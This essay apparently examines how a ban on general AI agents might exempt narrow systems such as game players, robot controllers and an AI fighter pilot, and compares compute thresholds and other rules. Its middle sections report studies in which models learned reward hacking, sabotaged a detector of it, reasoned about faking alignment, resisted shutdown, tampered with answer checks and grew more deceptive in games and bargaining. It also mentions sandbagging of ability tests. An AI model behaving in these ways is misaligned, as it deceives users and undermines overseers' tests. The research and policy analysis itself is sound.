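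None of these controllers needed general ability, so a ban on general agents could still allow all of these controllers. Fast flight with one camera and a small computer would help people inspect bridges or search collapsed buildings, but it would be just as useful for an attack drone.

### A learned fighter pilot

In 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest for AI pilots in simulated F-16 fighter jets. The winning program, which Heron Systems had trained by reinforcement learning, then beat an experienced human pilot five to nil. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers in the agency's Air Combat Evolution programme loaded their software onto a modified F-16, the X-62A, less than three years after such simulated fights. The software later flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.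 DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first tests of their kind in the air.

The work no longer depends on one special aircraft. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) reported that an AI agent was controlling one of a group of F-16s that it and the Air Force had converted for such tests. The following month, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) described eight flights in which AI agents used an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights, and the next step is combat beyond visual range.

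A policy that can only fly a fighter in combat is about as narrow as a policy that can only walk. If someone armed the aircraft and let the policy decide when to fire, it could kill people without any knowledge of language, money or computers. Developers can also use simulated networks to train systems to attack computer networks.

Supporters of an exemption can reply that this is a matter for weapons control. A tool-only regime is meant to stop people from losing control of AI, and a dogfighting policy can't copy itself to another computer, raise money or talk anyone out of shutting it down. It does nothing until people fuel the aircraft and launch it. Governments that want to restrict such weapons already have other means, including the laws of war and the long-running United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The EU's AI Act leaves out systems used only for military purposes.

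This reply is mostly right. A rule against general agents would be a poor way to control weapons, since it would miss almost all of them. But this also means that exempting a system because it is narrow doesn't show that it is safe, and Aguirre's licensing tiers don't assume that narrow systems are safe.

Narrow weapons could also make it more dangerous to lose control of a general agent. If the agent could call on a fighter-pilot policy, much as the planner in Google's robots calls on a separate action model, it could do harm with a weapon it might not have been able to build itself. Banning general agents would prevent this, provided the ban works.

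People who build such systems also expect to learn more than how to win dogfights. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, says in an account from Edwards Air Force Base that dogfighting was a problem to solve so that the school could start testing autonomous AI in the air. He thinks the lessons apply to any task for an autonomous system. Those lessons are about engineering and testing, though, and the trained policy still only flies the aircraft.

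### The agent that ran past the coin

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when its designers choose the right reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a game in which a player runs from left to right to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

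Langosco and colleagues wanted to separate this from simple incompetence. They compare two explanations of the agent's behaviour τ (tau) in the new setting:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · w(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · w(d), summed over possible unoptimised policies d

Here w is the weight each possibility gets in advance. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and p_agent is, on average, larger than p_device. This means that competent pursuit of some other goal explains its behaviour better than aimlessness does.

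An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got a randomly placed coin in 59 per cent of levels, against 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found similar errors in other games. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce, and when keys were plentiful, it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

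Varying the training levels largely prevents the CoinRun error. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of them greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough. Both remedies depend on the designer noticing what needs to vary.

In all of these experiments, the wrong goal affected only what the agent did in the game. The CoinRun agent's only outputs are the game's controls, and "run to the right" means nothing in a web browser. For this kind of network, it seems safe to assume that bad behaviour stays within the task. But it can still do harm there if the task is dangerous. For example, if an AI fighter pilot had only met hostile aircraft coming from one direction in training, it might identify enemies by their direction in real combat.

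### Cheating that spreads

In 2016 OpenAI trained a small network on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The network learned to circle the boat in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. This is reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The behavior had no wider consequences because the network could only steer the boat.

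Language models can respond quite differently to bad training. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples to train GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, which the original GPT-4o almost never did. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and did not find it when they changed the requests to say that the insecure code was for teaching.

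That training was by imitation, and the examples were plainly harmful. Later in 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues used milder examples in *School of Reward Hacks*. They trained four models to imitate about a thousand cases of cheating on trivial tasks, such as stuffing a poem with words that a careless grader was looking for. The models then cheated on new tasks. GPT-4.1 also encouraged users to poison their husbands, fantasised about dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down, but not all the models became misaligned in these broader ways.

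The training in Anthropic's November 2025 study was closer to how companies train agents. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues first taught a model about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then applied reinforcement learning in real Anthropic training environments where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it got worse on every measure of misalignment they used. It tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts when asked to help build a detector for such cheating, known as reward hacking. Half of its responses to questions about its goals included reasoning about pretending to be aligned.

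Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would usually fail. The prompt mentioned tricks such as ending the program before the tests ran. Training took only 24 updates. They then averaged ten measures of misconduct, including whether the model would frame a human colleague to gain influence. Models that had learned to cheat scored 0.25 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, clearly worse than models trained in a version where the tricks didn't work.

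Cheating doesn't always spread this far. Researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a much wider range of hackable programming tasks, and found that both models cheated in some new environments but showed essentially no broader misalignment. Both models do become misaligned when they imitate bad examples, so they aren't immune. The varied tasks may have taught them a collection of separate tricks instead of a general character, or the training may not have been long or strong enough.

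The context of the cheating also matters. When Jose and Stastny added a line to the prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, the model cheated just as much but scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same effect and called the method inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny suggest that a model has already learned from human writing that cheats tend to be bad in other ways, so learning to cheat brings out other bad behavior too. This would explain why the boat in *CoastRunners* was harmless outside its game, since a network that starts from random weights has not learned that association from human writing.

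This association is hard to remove in advance. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were higher than before, at 0.37 to 0.55. A developer who relied only on the model's stated opinions would have wrongly predicted the effect of further training.

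None of these experiments suggests that a language model becomes dishonest by learning to play chess well. A good chess move breaks no rules, and any deception it involves is a kind the opponent has agreed to. A badly built game is more worrying, because a model might learn to exploit the scoring program. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the check on their answers. Some learned to tamper, and they later cheated on ordinary programming tests too, though less often on harder ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a pattern in which success at easy forms of cheating makes a model more likely to exploit its evaluator later.

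### Misconduct that standard tests miss

Mixing games with plenty of ordinary training might hide the problem without solving it. Dubiński and colleagues tested a similar idea by training GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25 per cent, and it was still 22.3 per cent when only 20 per cent of the mixture was insecure code.

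In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip. Inoculation prompts had a related weakness, since a later prompt with similar wording could bring the misconduct back, even if it meant the opposite.

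Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found more generally that test questions produced less misconduct the further they were from the training examples, as measured by the original model's internal activity. The average rank correlation between distance and misconduct was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data (−1 would mean that misconduct always fell as distance increased). If this also applies to games, bad habits from a game should show up mostly in situations that the model represents as similar to the game. A test made up of general questions could easily miss them.

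### Games that reward lying

Some games reward deception even when nobody cheats. In Werewolf, for example, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and have to persuade the others that they don't. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on Werewolf and two other hidden-role games. The model first imitated winning play by stronger models. It then played against Google's Gemma-3-27B, with a reward that depended mainly on whether its side won.

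The reward changed how the model deceived people more than how often. When the model was on the hidden team, the share of its speeches that accused a player its information showed to be innocent rose from 22 to 34 per cent after 180 updates. The share containing a statement its information showed to be false fell from 13 to 8 per cent. Other players can check a false statement against the record of the game, but they can't easily disprove a suspicion.

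He and his colleagues then tested the model outside the games, in 290 conversations where an assistant had a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product. The table shows the percentage of conversations in each category.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
| After imitation | 26.2 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| After 180 updates on winning | 20.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
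| After 240 updates on winning | 23.9 | 45.3 | 30.8 |

A partial lie here means concealing something or giving an evasive answer. Rewarding the model for winning therefore replaced many outright lies with partial ones, and had no clear effect on how often it told the truth. The same change occurred inside the games, which suggests that the behaviour carried over. Whether this makes the model more deceptive is a matter of judgement, because a customer would hear fewer false statements but may find evasions harder to spot than lies.

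The games may also have taught the model some honesty, because most players win by sharing what they know. In Werewolf, one villager, the Seer, can secretly check whether another player is a werewolf. After training, the model's Seers announced their findings in 63 per cent of speeches, up from 35. The study by He and colleagues had no comparison model trained on games without deception, so nobody can tell how much of the change outside the games came from the hidden roles.

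The model's skill at deceiving was fairly narrow. On the hidden team, its win rate against Gemma rose from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent, but it stayed at 37.5 per cent against a model it hadn't trained with. Rewarding a model for winning can also teach it little. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that training on wins and losses alone gave erratic results across six social deduction games. Models learned more reliably when the reward measured a specific skill, such as guessing who was on which team or changing other players' votes, and human judges rated the resulting play as more persuasive. A developer who wanted to train a model to manipulate would do better to reward influence directly than to reward winning.

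Bargaining is a game in the economist's sense, and training models to bargain had a plainer effect on honesty. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over goods such as rice and soap, with a private maximum price for the buyer and a private minimum for the seller. They trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its profit, with no reward for deception. Another model rated its honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). Training as a buyer lowered the score by 0.35, and training as a seller lowered it by up to 0.72. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's maximum, so the buyer lost money. Honesty also fell when the model bargained over more expensive goods, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues didn't test the model outside bargaining.

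El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, saw a similar tendency when they trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. Misconduct rose in nine of ten comparisons, although the models were told to stay truthful. The absolute changes were mostly small. For example, the share of Qwen3-8B's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent. Disinformation in its social-media posts rose from 1.7 to as much as 4.8 per cent, but it fell in posts by the other model, Llama. The tests used new products, candidates and news stories within the same three tasks, so they don't show whether the models also became less honest on other tasks.

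*Four Bridges* (2026) measures how readily models deceive one another in a game. Two methods for making models more honest, both developed in other settings, also reduced deception in this game. If honesty can carry over into a game, dishonesty learned in a game could plausibly carry over to other settings, though this evidence is indirect. *Four Bridges* also speculates that if models acquire a tendency to deceive during training, it is unlikely to be specific to one game and may appear wherever the incentives are similar. Many commercial agents will face such incentives, because they have a goal and know things that the other party doesn't.

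## Where the line could be drawn, tested on eight training runs

A government that banned autonomous general agents would have to decide which training runs the ban covers, and it could write at least six kinds of rule. All six would stop or restrict a frontier language model that trains in thousands of environments, and nearly all would allow a robot to be trained to walk, but they would treat many of the cases between these two differently. A limit on compute produces some of the oddest results, although it seems the most objective of the six.

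### Six rules and eight runs

- Domain list: exempt a run if all its environments appear on an official list, such as chess, Go, walking and driving.
- Ability test: exempt a system if it fails a test of general ability.
- Starting weights: cover any run that begins from a general pretrained model.
- Compute threshold: cover any run above a set number of operations. The figure here is 10²² FLOP, the point at which Scher and colleagues' treaty would require permission.
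- Output type: cover any system that can produce text, code or commands to a computer, and exempt those that produce only game moves or machine movements.
- Case by case: make every developer ask permission, which officials give if the methods are on an approved list and the project looks narrow.

Five of the eight runs start from random weights: ANYmal's walking policy; AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind built just before AlphaZero; OpenAI Five, the team of programs that beat the world champions at *Dota 2*; a policy that learns to drive from camera images; and a policy that flies a fighter in simulated combat. The other three start from general models: a vision-language-action model like π0.7, the language model Xie and colleagues trained on Snake and a rotation puzzle, and a frontier model for which games are a small part of training.

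| Run | Domain list | Ability test | Starting weights | Compute threshold | Output type | Case by case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking policy | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Probably approved |
| AlphaGo Zero | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Depends on the count | Exempt | Probably approved |
| OpenAI Five | Exempt if *Dota 2* is listed | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Probably approved |
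| Driving policy | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Depends on its size | Exempt | Probably approved |
| Robot model like π0.7 | Exempt if all its jobs are listed | Unclear | Covered | Depends on the count | Depends on the design | Unclear |
| Language model on Snake | Exempt if Snake is listed | Probably covered | Covered | Exempt, unless pretraining counts | Covered | Unclear |
| Frontier model | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Probably refused |
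| Air-combat policy | Covered unless listed | Exempt | Exempt | Probably exempt | Exempt | Depends on weapons policy |

A tool-only regime should presumably exempt the first four runs and cover the frontier model. Exempting the fighter policy is acceptable because weapons are a matter for other laws. Whether to exempt the robot model and the Snake run is debatable. By this standard, the domain list, the ability test, the starting-weights rule and the output rule all classify the clear cases correctly, so the choice among them depends on what an inspector can check and how easily a developer could mislabel a run.

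### Reading the environment's code

To apply a domain list, an inspector would read the environment's code and compare it with the listed activity. This is easy for chess, because its rules are short and public. It is much harder for "video games", because that category would include a computer terminal disguised as a text adventure. A careful list would therefore name particular games and machines. People who invent a new board game or an unusual robot would then have to wait for officials to add it.

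For a run to be exempt, every environment in it would also need to qualify. Otherwise, a frontier developer could submit the chess and *StarCraft* parts of a much larger run as separate, exempt projects.

Even a careful list works badly for the Snake run. No reasonable official would call the game dangerous, and an inspector who read only the game's code would not learn that the player is a general model with seven billion weights. Calling the run a "game" is therefore misleading, even though the label accurately describes the environment.

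### Checking where the network started

An inspector applying the starting-weights rule would catch this immediately. A walking network with 200,000 weights fits in a file of less than a megabyte, while seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at the usual precision. File size alone isn't proof, so the inspector could also ask for the random seed that generated the starting weights, regenerate them, and repeat the first few updates to check that the results match. The earliest saved version of a network that started from random weights should also act at random.

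The rule isn't enough on its own, because every language model also starts from random weights. Unless another rule covered pretraining on text, a company could legally train a new general model from scratch. A developer could also start a small network from random weights and train it to imitate a general model's answers, which would pass on some of the general model's abilities without copying any weights. To catch this, the inspector would also have to examine the training data.

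The rule would require permission for some harmless work. A student who adapts a small language model to play noughts and crosses would have to apply. A carmaker whose driving policy includes an off-the-shelf image recogniser might have to apply too, depending on how the law defined "general". More seriously, the rule would exempt the "superlearner" that David Silver's company hopes to train.

### Checking what the network can produce

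An output rule is easy to apply to AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues encoded each position as a stack of grids and each move as an entry in a fixed set, using only the rules of the game. An inspector could confirm from the network's final layer that it cannot output text.

A developer training a language model might describe its outputs misleadingly without lying. Xie and colleagues' environment accepts four moves, so a form that asked for the "action space" would list four options. But the model writes out its reasoning before naming a move, and it can write anything. The inspector therefore needs to check what the network can produce, regardless of what the environment accepts.

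Robot models are harder to classify because π0-FAST outputs movements as tokens and π0.7 uses a separate action expert. A rule that covered one and exempted the other would depend on an engineering choice that has little to do with danger. Developers might then choose the exempted design.

A short list of outputs doesn't make communication impossible either. With four possible moves, a sequence of four has 4⁴ = 256 combinations, more than enough to give each letter of the English alphabet its own code. But the network would first have to learn English, and an inspector could tell from its data and environment whether it had any chance to do so. A policy that controls a mouse and keyboard doesn't need such a code because it can type.

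### Testing in time

An ability test measures what the ban is about, but the result may arrive after the dangerous system exists. Officials can avoid this delay when a run starts from an existing model by testing that model before any further training. For a run that starts from random weights, they would have to test saved versions during training. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow this for larger runs. Its technical body could request copies of the model during training and order a pause if they showed worrying abilities or behaviour.

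A developer who wants an exemption also has a reason to make its system fail the official test. It could train the model to perform badly, or submit a damaged version and repair it later, perhaps by blending in the original weights. A low score can also mislead when the developer hasn't tampered with the model, as Claude Opus 4.6's early score on ARC-AGI-3 would have done.

### Counting the operations in a game

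Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, publishes estimates of the compute used to train thousands of them. These are its figures for some well-known game-playing systems and one racing drone:

| System | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | *StarCraft II* | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| OpenAI Five | *Dota 2* | 6.7 × 10²² |
| Student of Games | Chess, Go, poker and one other board game | 3.7 × 10²² |
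| DeepMind's XLand agent | Games in one simulated 3D world | 2.4 × 10²² |
| OpenAI Five Rerun | *Dota 2*, trained again | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Gato | Games, conversation, captions and a robot arm | 4.0 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi or Go | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| KataGo | Go | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Swift | Drone racing | 5.3 × 10¹⁶ |

A threshold of 10²² FLOP would cover the first five runs in the table and exempt the rest. Gato, which has the widest range of abilities of the eight, would be exempt, while OpenAI Five, which can only play *Dota 2*, would need permission. Compute is a reasonable guide to ability among systems of the same kind, but it is a poor guide to generality when the systems are this different.

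Small robot controllers would fall far below the threshold. ANYmal's policy trained for twenty minutes on a workstation graphics card that performs about 4 × 10¹³ operations a second. It therefore used at most 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 1/200,000 of the threshold, even if the physics simulation counts.

AlphaGo Zero is much harder to place, because its total depends on what counts as training. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a 40-day run with 3.1 million updates, each on a batch of 2,048 positions. One evaluation of a position by the network takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. An update takes roughly three times as many per position, because the algorithm also has to work out how to change each weight. The updates therefore used

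3.1 × 10⁶ × 2,048 × 3 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This matches Epoch AI's figure. But the program also played 29 million games against itself and ran 1,600 simulations before each move, with about one network evaluation per simulation. If the average game lasted 200 moves, self-play used

29 × 10⁶ × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The second count is almost 500 times the first. It puts AlphaGo Zero at more than thirty times the treaty's threshold for permission, while the first puts it far below that threshold.

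Experts have used both counts. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That is about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, though OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), a report for Epoch AI, listed AlphaGo Zero and its sister program AlphaGo Master as the first models to exceed 10²³ FLOP. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* still counted two models from 2017 above that line. Epoch AI has since lowered its estimates for both AlphaGo programs to below 10²¹ FLOP, while AlphaStar, which was missing from the 2024 list, is now slightly above 10²³.

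Neither count is a mistake. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's figures, explains that an estimate may be based on either chip-hours or gradient updates, and the two can differ enormously when a system generates its own data. Estimates that Epoch AI rates "confident" have a margin of about a factor of three in each direction, and speculative ones have a factor of 31. Even with the smaller margin, the Rerun of OpenAI Five could fall on either side of 10²².

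The treaty's definition of a training run includes "iterative self-play", so an inspector would probably use the larger count. A developer's lawyer could reply that playing games only produces data, and that only the updates optimise anything. Outside games, the same argument could hide much of the compute used in the training a tool-only regime is meant to limit, because a language model in agentic training writes a great deal of text while it practises.

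If the treaty counted self-play, it might even cover chess training. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 chips to generate AlphaZero's games and only 64 to train its networks. Each of the 5,000 could perform at most 92 trillion simple operations a second, so together they could perform at most 1.5 × 10²² over the nine hours of chess training. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent of the peak rate, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, so the real total was probably just under the threshold. The chips worked at a lower numerical precision than the treaty's standard format, but the treaty would count their operations in full.

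### The Snake run falls below the threshold

Xie and colleagues trained their model on six NVIDIA A100 chips. Each can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the usual precision, so six can perform 1.9 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, they would take

10²² ÷ (1.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 5.3 million seconds

or about 62 days, to reach the threshold. At 30 to 50 per cent of the peak rate, they would take four to seven months.

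The actual run was much smaller. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with seven billion weights would need to process about 240 billion tokens to reach 10²² FLOP. Xie and colleagues used 72,000 samples across their two games. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens per sample, the total would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a developer could give the model about 300 times as much game training without needing permission.

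Inspectors might not know where the chips were. The treaty would require developers to move a group of chips into a declared facility only if the group was more powerful than 16 H100s, and six A100s are only about as powerful as two H100s. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so their limits make a very large secret run impractical. The limits do much less to prevent modest further training of a model that is already general.

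The result changes if the law also counts the compute that went into the original model. Epoch AI includes that compute in its totals and records the later training separately. Llama 2-7B, an older model of about the same size, took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, so on this count even a single update of game training would put a seven-billion-weight model over the line. The threshold would then work much like the starting-weights rule, except that it would exempt small pretrained models. A frontier model is above the line on either count. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a thousandth of that spent on games would still be 5 × 10²³.

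A cruder way to stay below a threshold would be to divide a run into ten parts, each starting where the last one finished, and report each as a separate small run. The law would have to add the parts together, as California's SB 53 does. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to include systems that supply the training material. A separate network played the games for the Snake run, and an AI model called Hunyuan3D made the objects for the rotation puzzle.

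A fixed threshold also covers different systems as time passes. Rahman and colleagues found that a handful of models exceeded 10²² FLOP in 2020 and hundreds did by 2024, so they suggest that a threshold meant to follow the frontier may have to rise. For games, the compute needed has fallen. The robotics researcher Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the open-source project KataGo had cut the compute needed to train a very strong Go program fortyfold. Reducing the larger count for AlphaGo Zero by the same factor gives about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a run of that size would no longer need permission.

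### Asking permission each time

Officials who review each run could consider its starting weights, network size, observation and output formats, environment code and list of tasks together. They could approve a small Snake experiment, refuse a large experiment on varied games, and ask for more evidence about a robot model, distinctions that no fixed rule in the table can make.

Approving each run separately would take an enormous amount of work. A robotics team can train a policy in minutes and usually has to correct its reward several times, so it might need many permissions a day. Officials could approve whole projects instead, but then a developer might describe the first version honestly and later replace the small network with a language model. Scher and colleagues would limit this problem by reviewing only runs above 10²² FLOP and by agreeing in advance which small changes a developer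 may make during training.

A list of approved methods doesn't help much in telling narrow training runs from general ones, because both often use the same methods. The list would mainly slow down people who try new methods on harmless problems. Officials would probably also tend to reject new methods, since the public would blame them for approving a disaster but would hardly notice if a walking robot were delayed.

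### The case for covering everything

The best argument against any exemption is that companies will arrange their work to qualify for it. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the LessWrong forum, compares this with tax avoidance. Multinational companies employ lawyers to keep them just inside the law, and the post's guess is that they still achieve perhaps 80 per cent of what the law was meant to prevent. Society can survive that much tax avoidance, but a ban on general agents would be worthless if companies mostly avoided it. Fines don't solve the problem if a company can treat them as a business expense.

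The post proposes copying nuclear treaties, which set exact limits such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that their numerical compute thresholds prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and they cite a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They define AI broadly because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to race towards superintelligence with a new method the wording didn't cover.

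Gato and ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 give this argument some support, because work on narrow specialists contributed to both.

However, an exact rule can be narrow. Nuclear treaties set exact limits on plutonium without restricting conventional weapons, and the lawyer's post says that a ban must still permit beneficial progress or governments will reject it. The lawyer calls compute caps a blunt proxy and would prefer limits on abilities such as systematic deception or an AI copying itself to other computers. But the post offers these only as examples, and they have the same timing problem as the ability test. AlphaGo Zero shows that a number can be less exact than it looks. Two inspectors would be less likely to disagree about whether a system fits the verbal definition "a network that starts from random weights and receives only the position on a chessboard" than about how many FLOP AlphaGo Zero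 used.

Someone could still argue that the stakes justify covering chess. Let *p* be the chance that a run of a certain kind produces a dangerous general agent, H the harm it would do and B the cost of covering such runs. On the simplest view, the law should cover them if

pH > B

Inspectors have limited time, so a tiny *p* may not be enough to justify covering a training run, even if H is human extinction. If they spend that time on thousands of robot controllers, they will have less for language models, and *p* will rise where it was already highest. *p* is also far smaller for a network that outputs only twelve joint angles than for a general model, because its training doesn't teach it how to act outside its task. Even Scher and colleagues would leave small runs alone.

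### The case for exempting everything except language models

A regulator could instead restrict only language models, including those that also handle images or control robots. This rule would be easy to explain, and an inspector could begin by asking whether the network, or any model it was built from, had been trained on text. It would also cover most of the largest training runs. Of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues listed above 10²³ FLOP, 69 were language models and another five combined language with vision. The European Commission's presumption about general-purpose models is a milder version of this rule. The evidence on transfer also supports it, since training on games improved language models in some other subjects but taught networks trained from scratch little that was useful elsewhere.

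Language models are today's route to general ability, but a law that covered only them could miss systems that get there another way. Scher and colleagues say a narrow definition would be easier to write if AI were never going to change. A superlearner would be exempt until it learned to use language. It might remain exempt even then if the legal test considered only training data. A system that learned to operate a computer from screenshots and rewards might also be exempt, although it would learn from some on-screen text.

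A high compute threshold for everything else would narrow this gap while restricting little research. None of the game-playing systems in the table above reaches 10²⁴ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero comes within a factor of about three of that figure if self-play counts, and AlphaStar is a factor of nine below it. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP for systems without language would have allowed all of this research, whereas one of 10²² would have covered five or more of the projects. The higher threshold would stop a superlearner only if developing general ability from scratch takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody yet knows whether it does.
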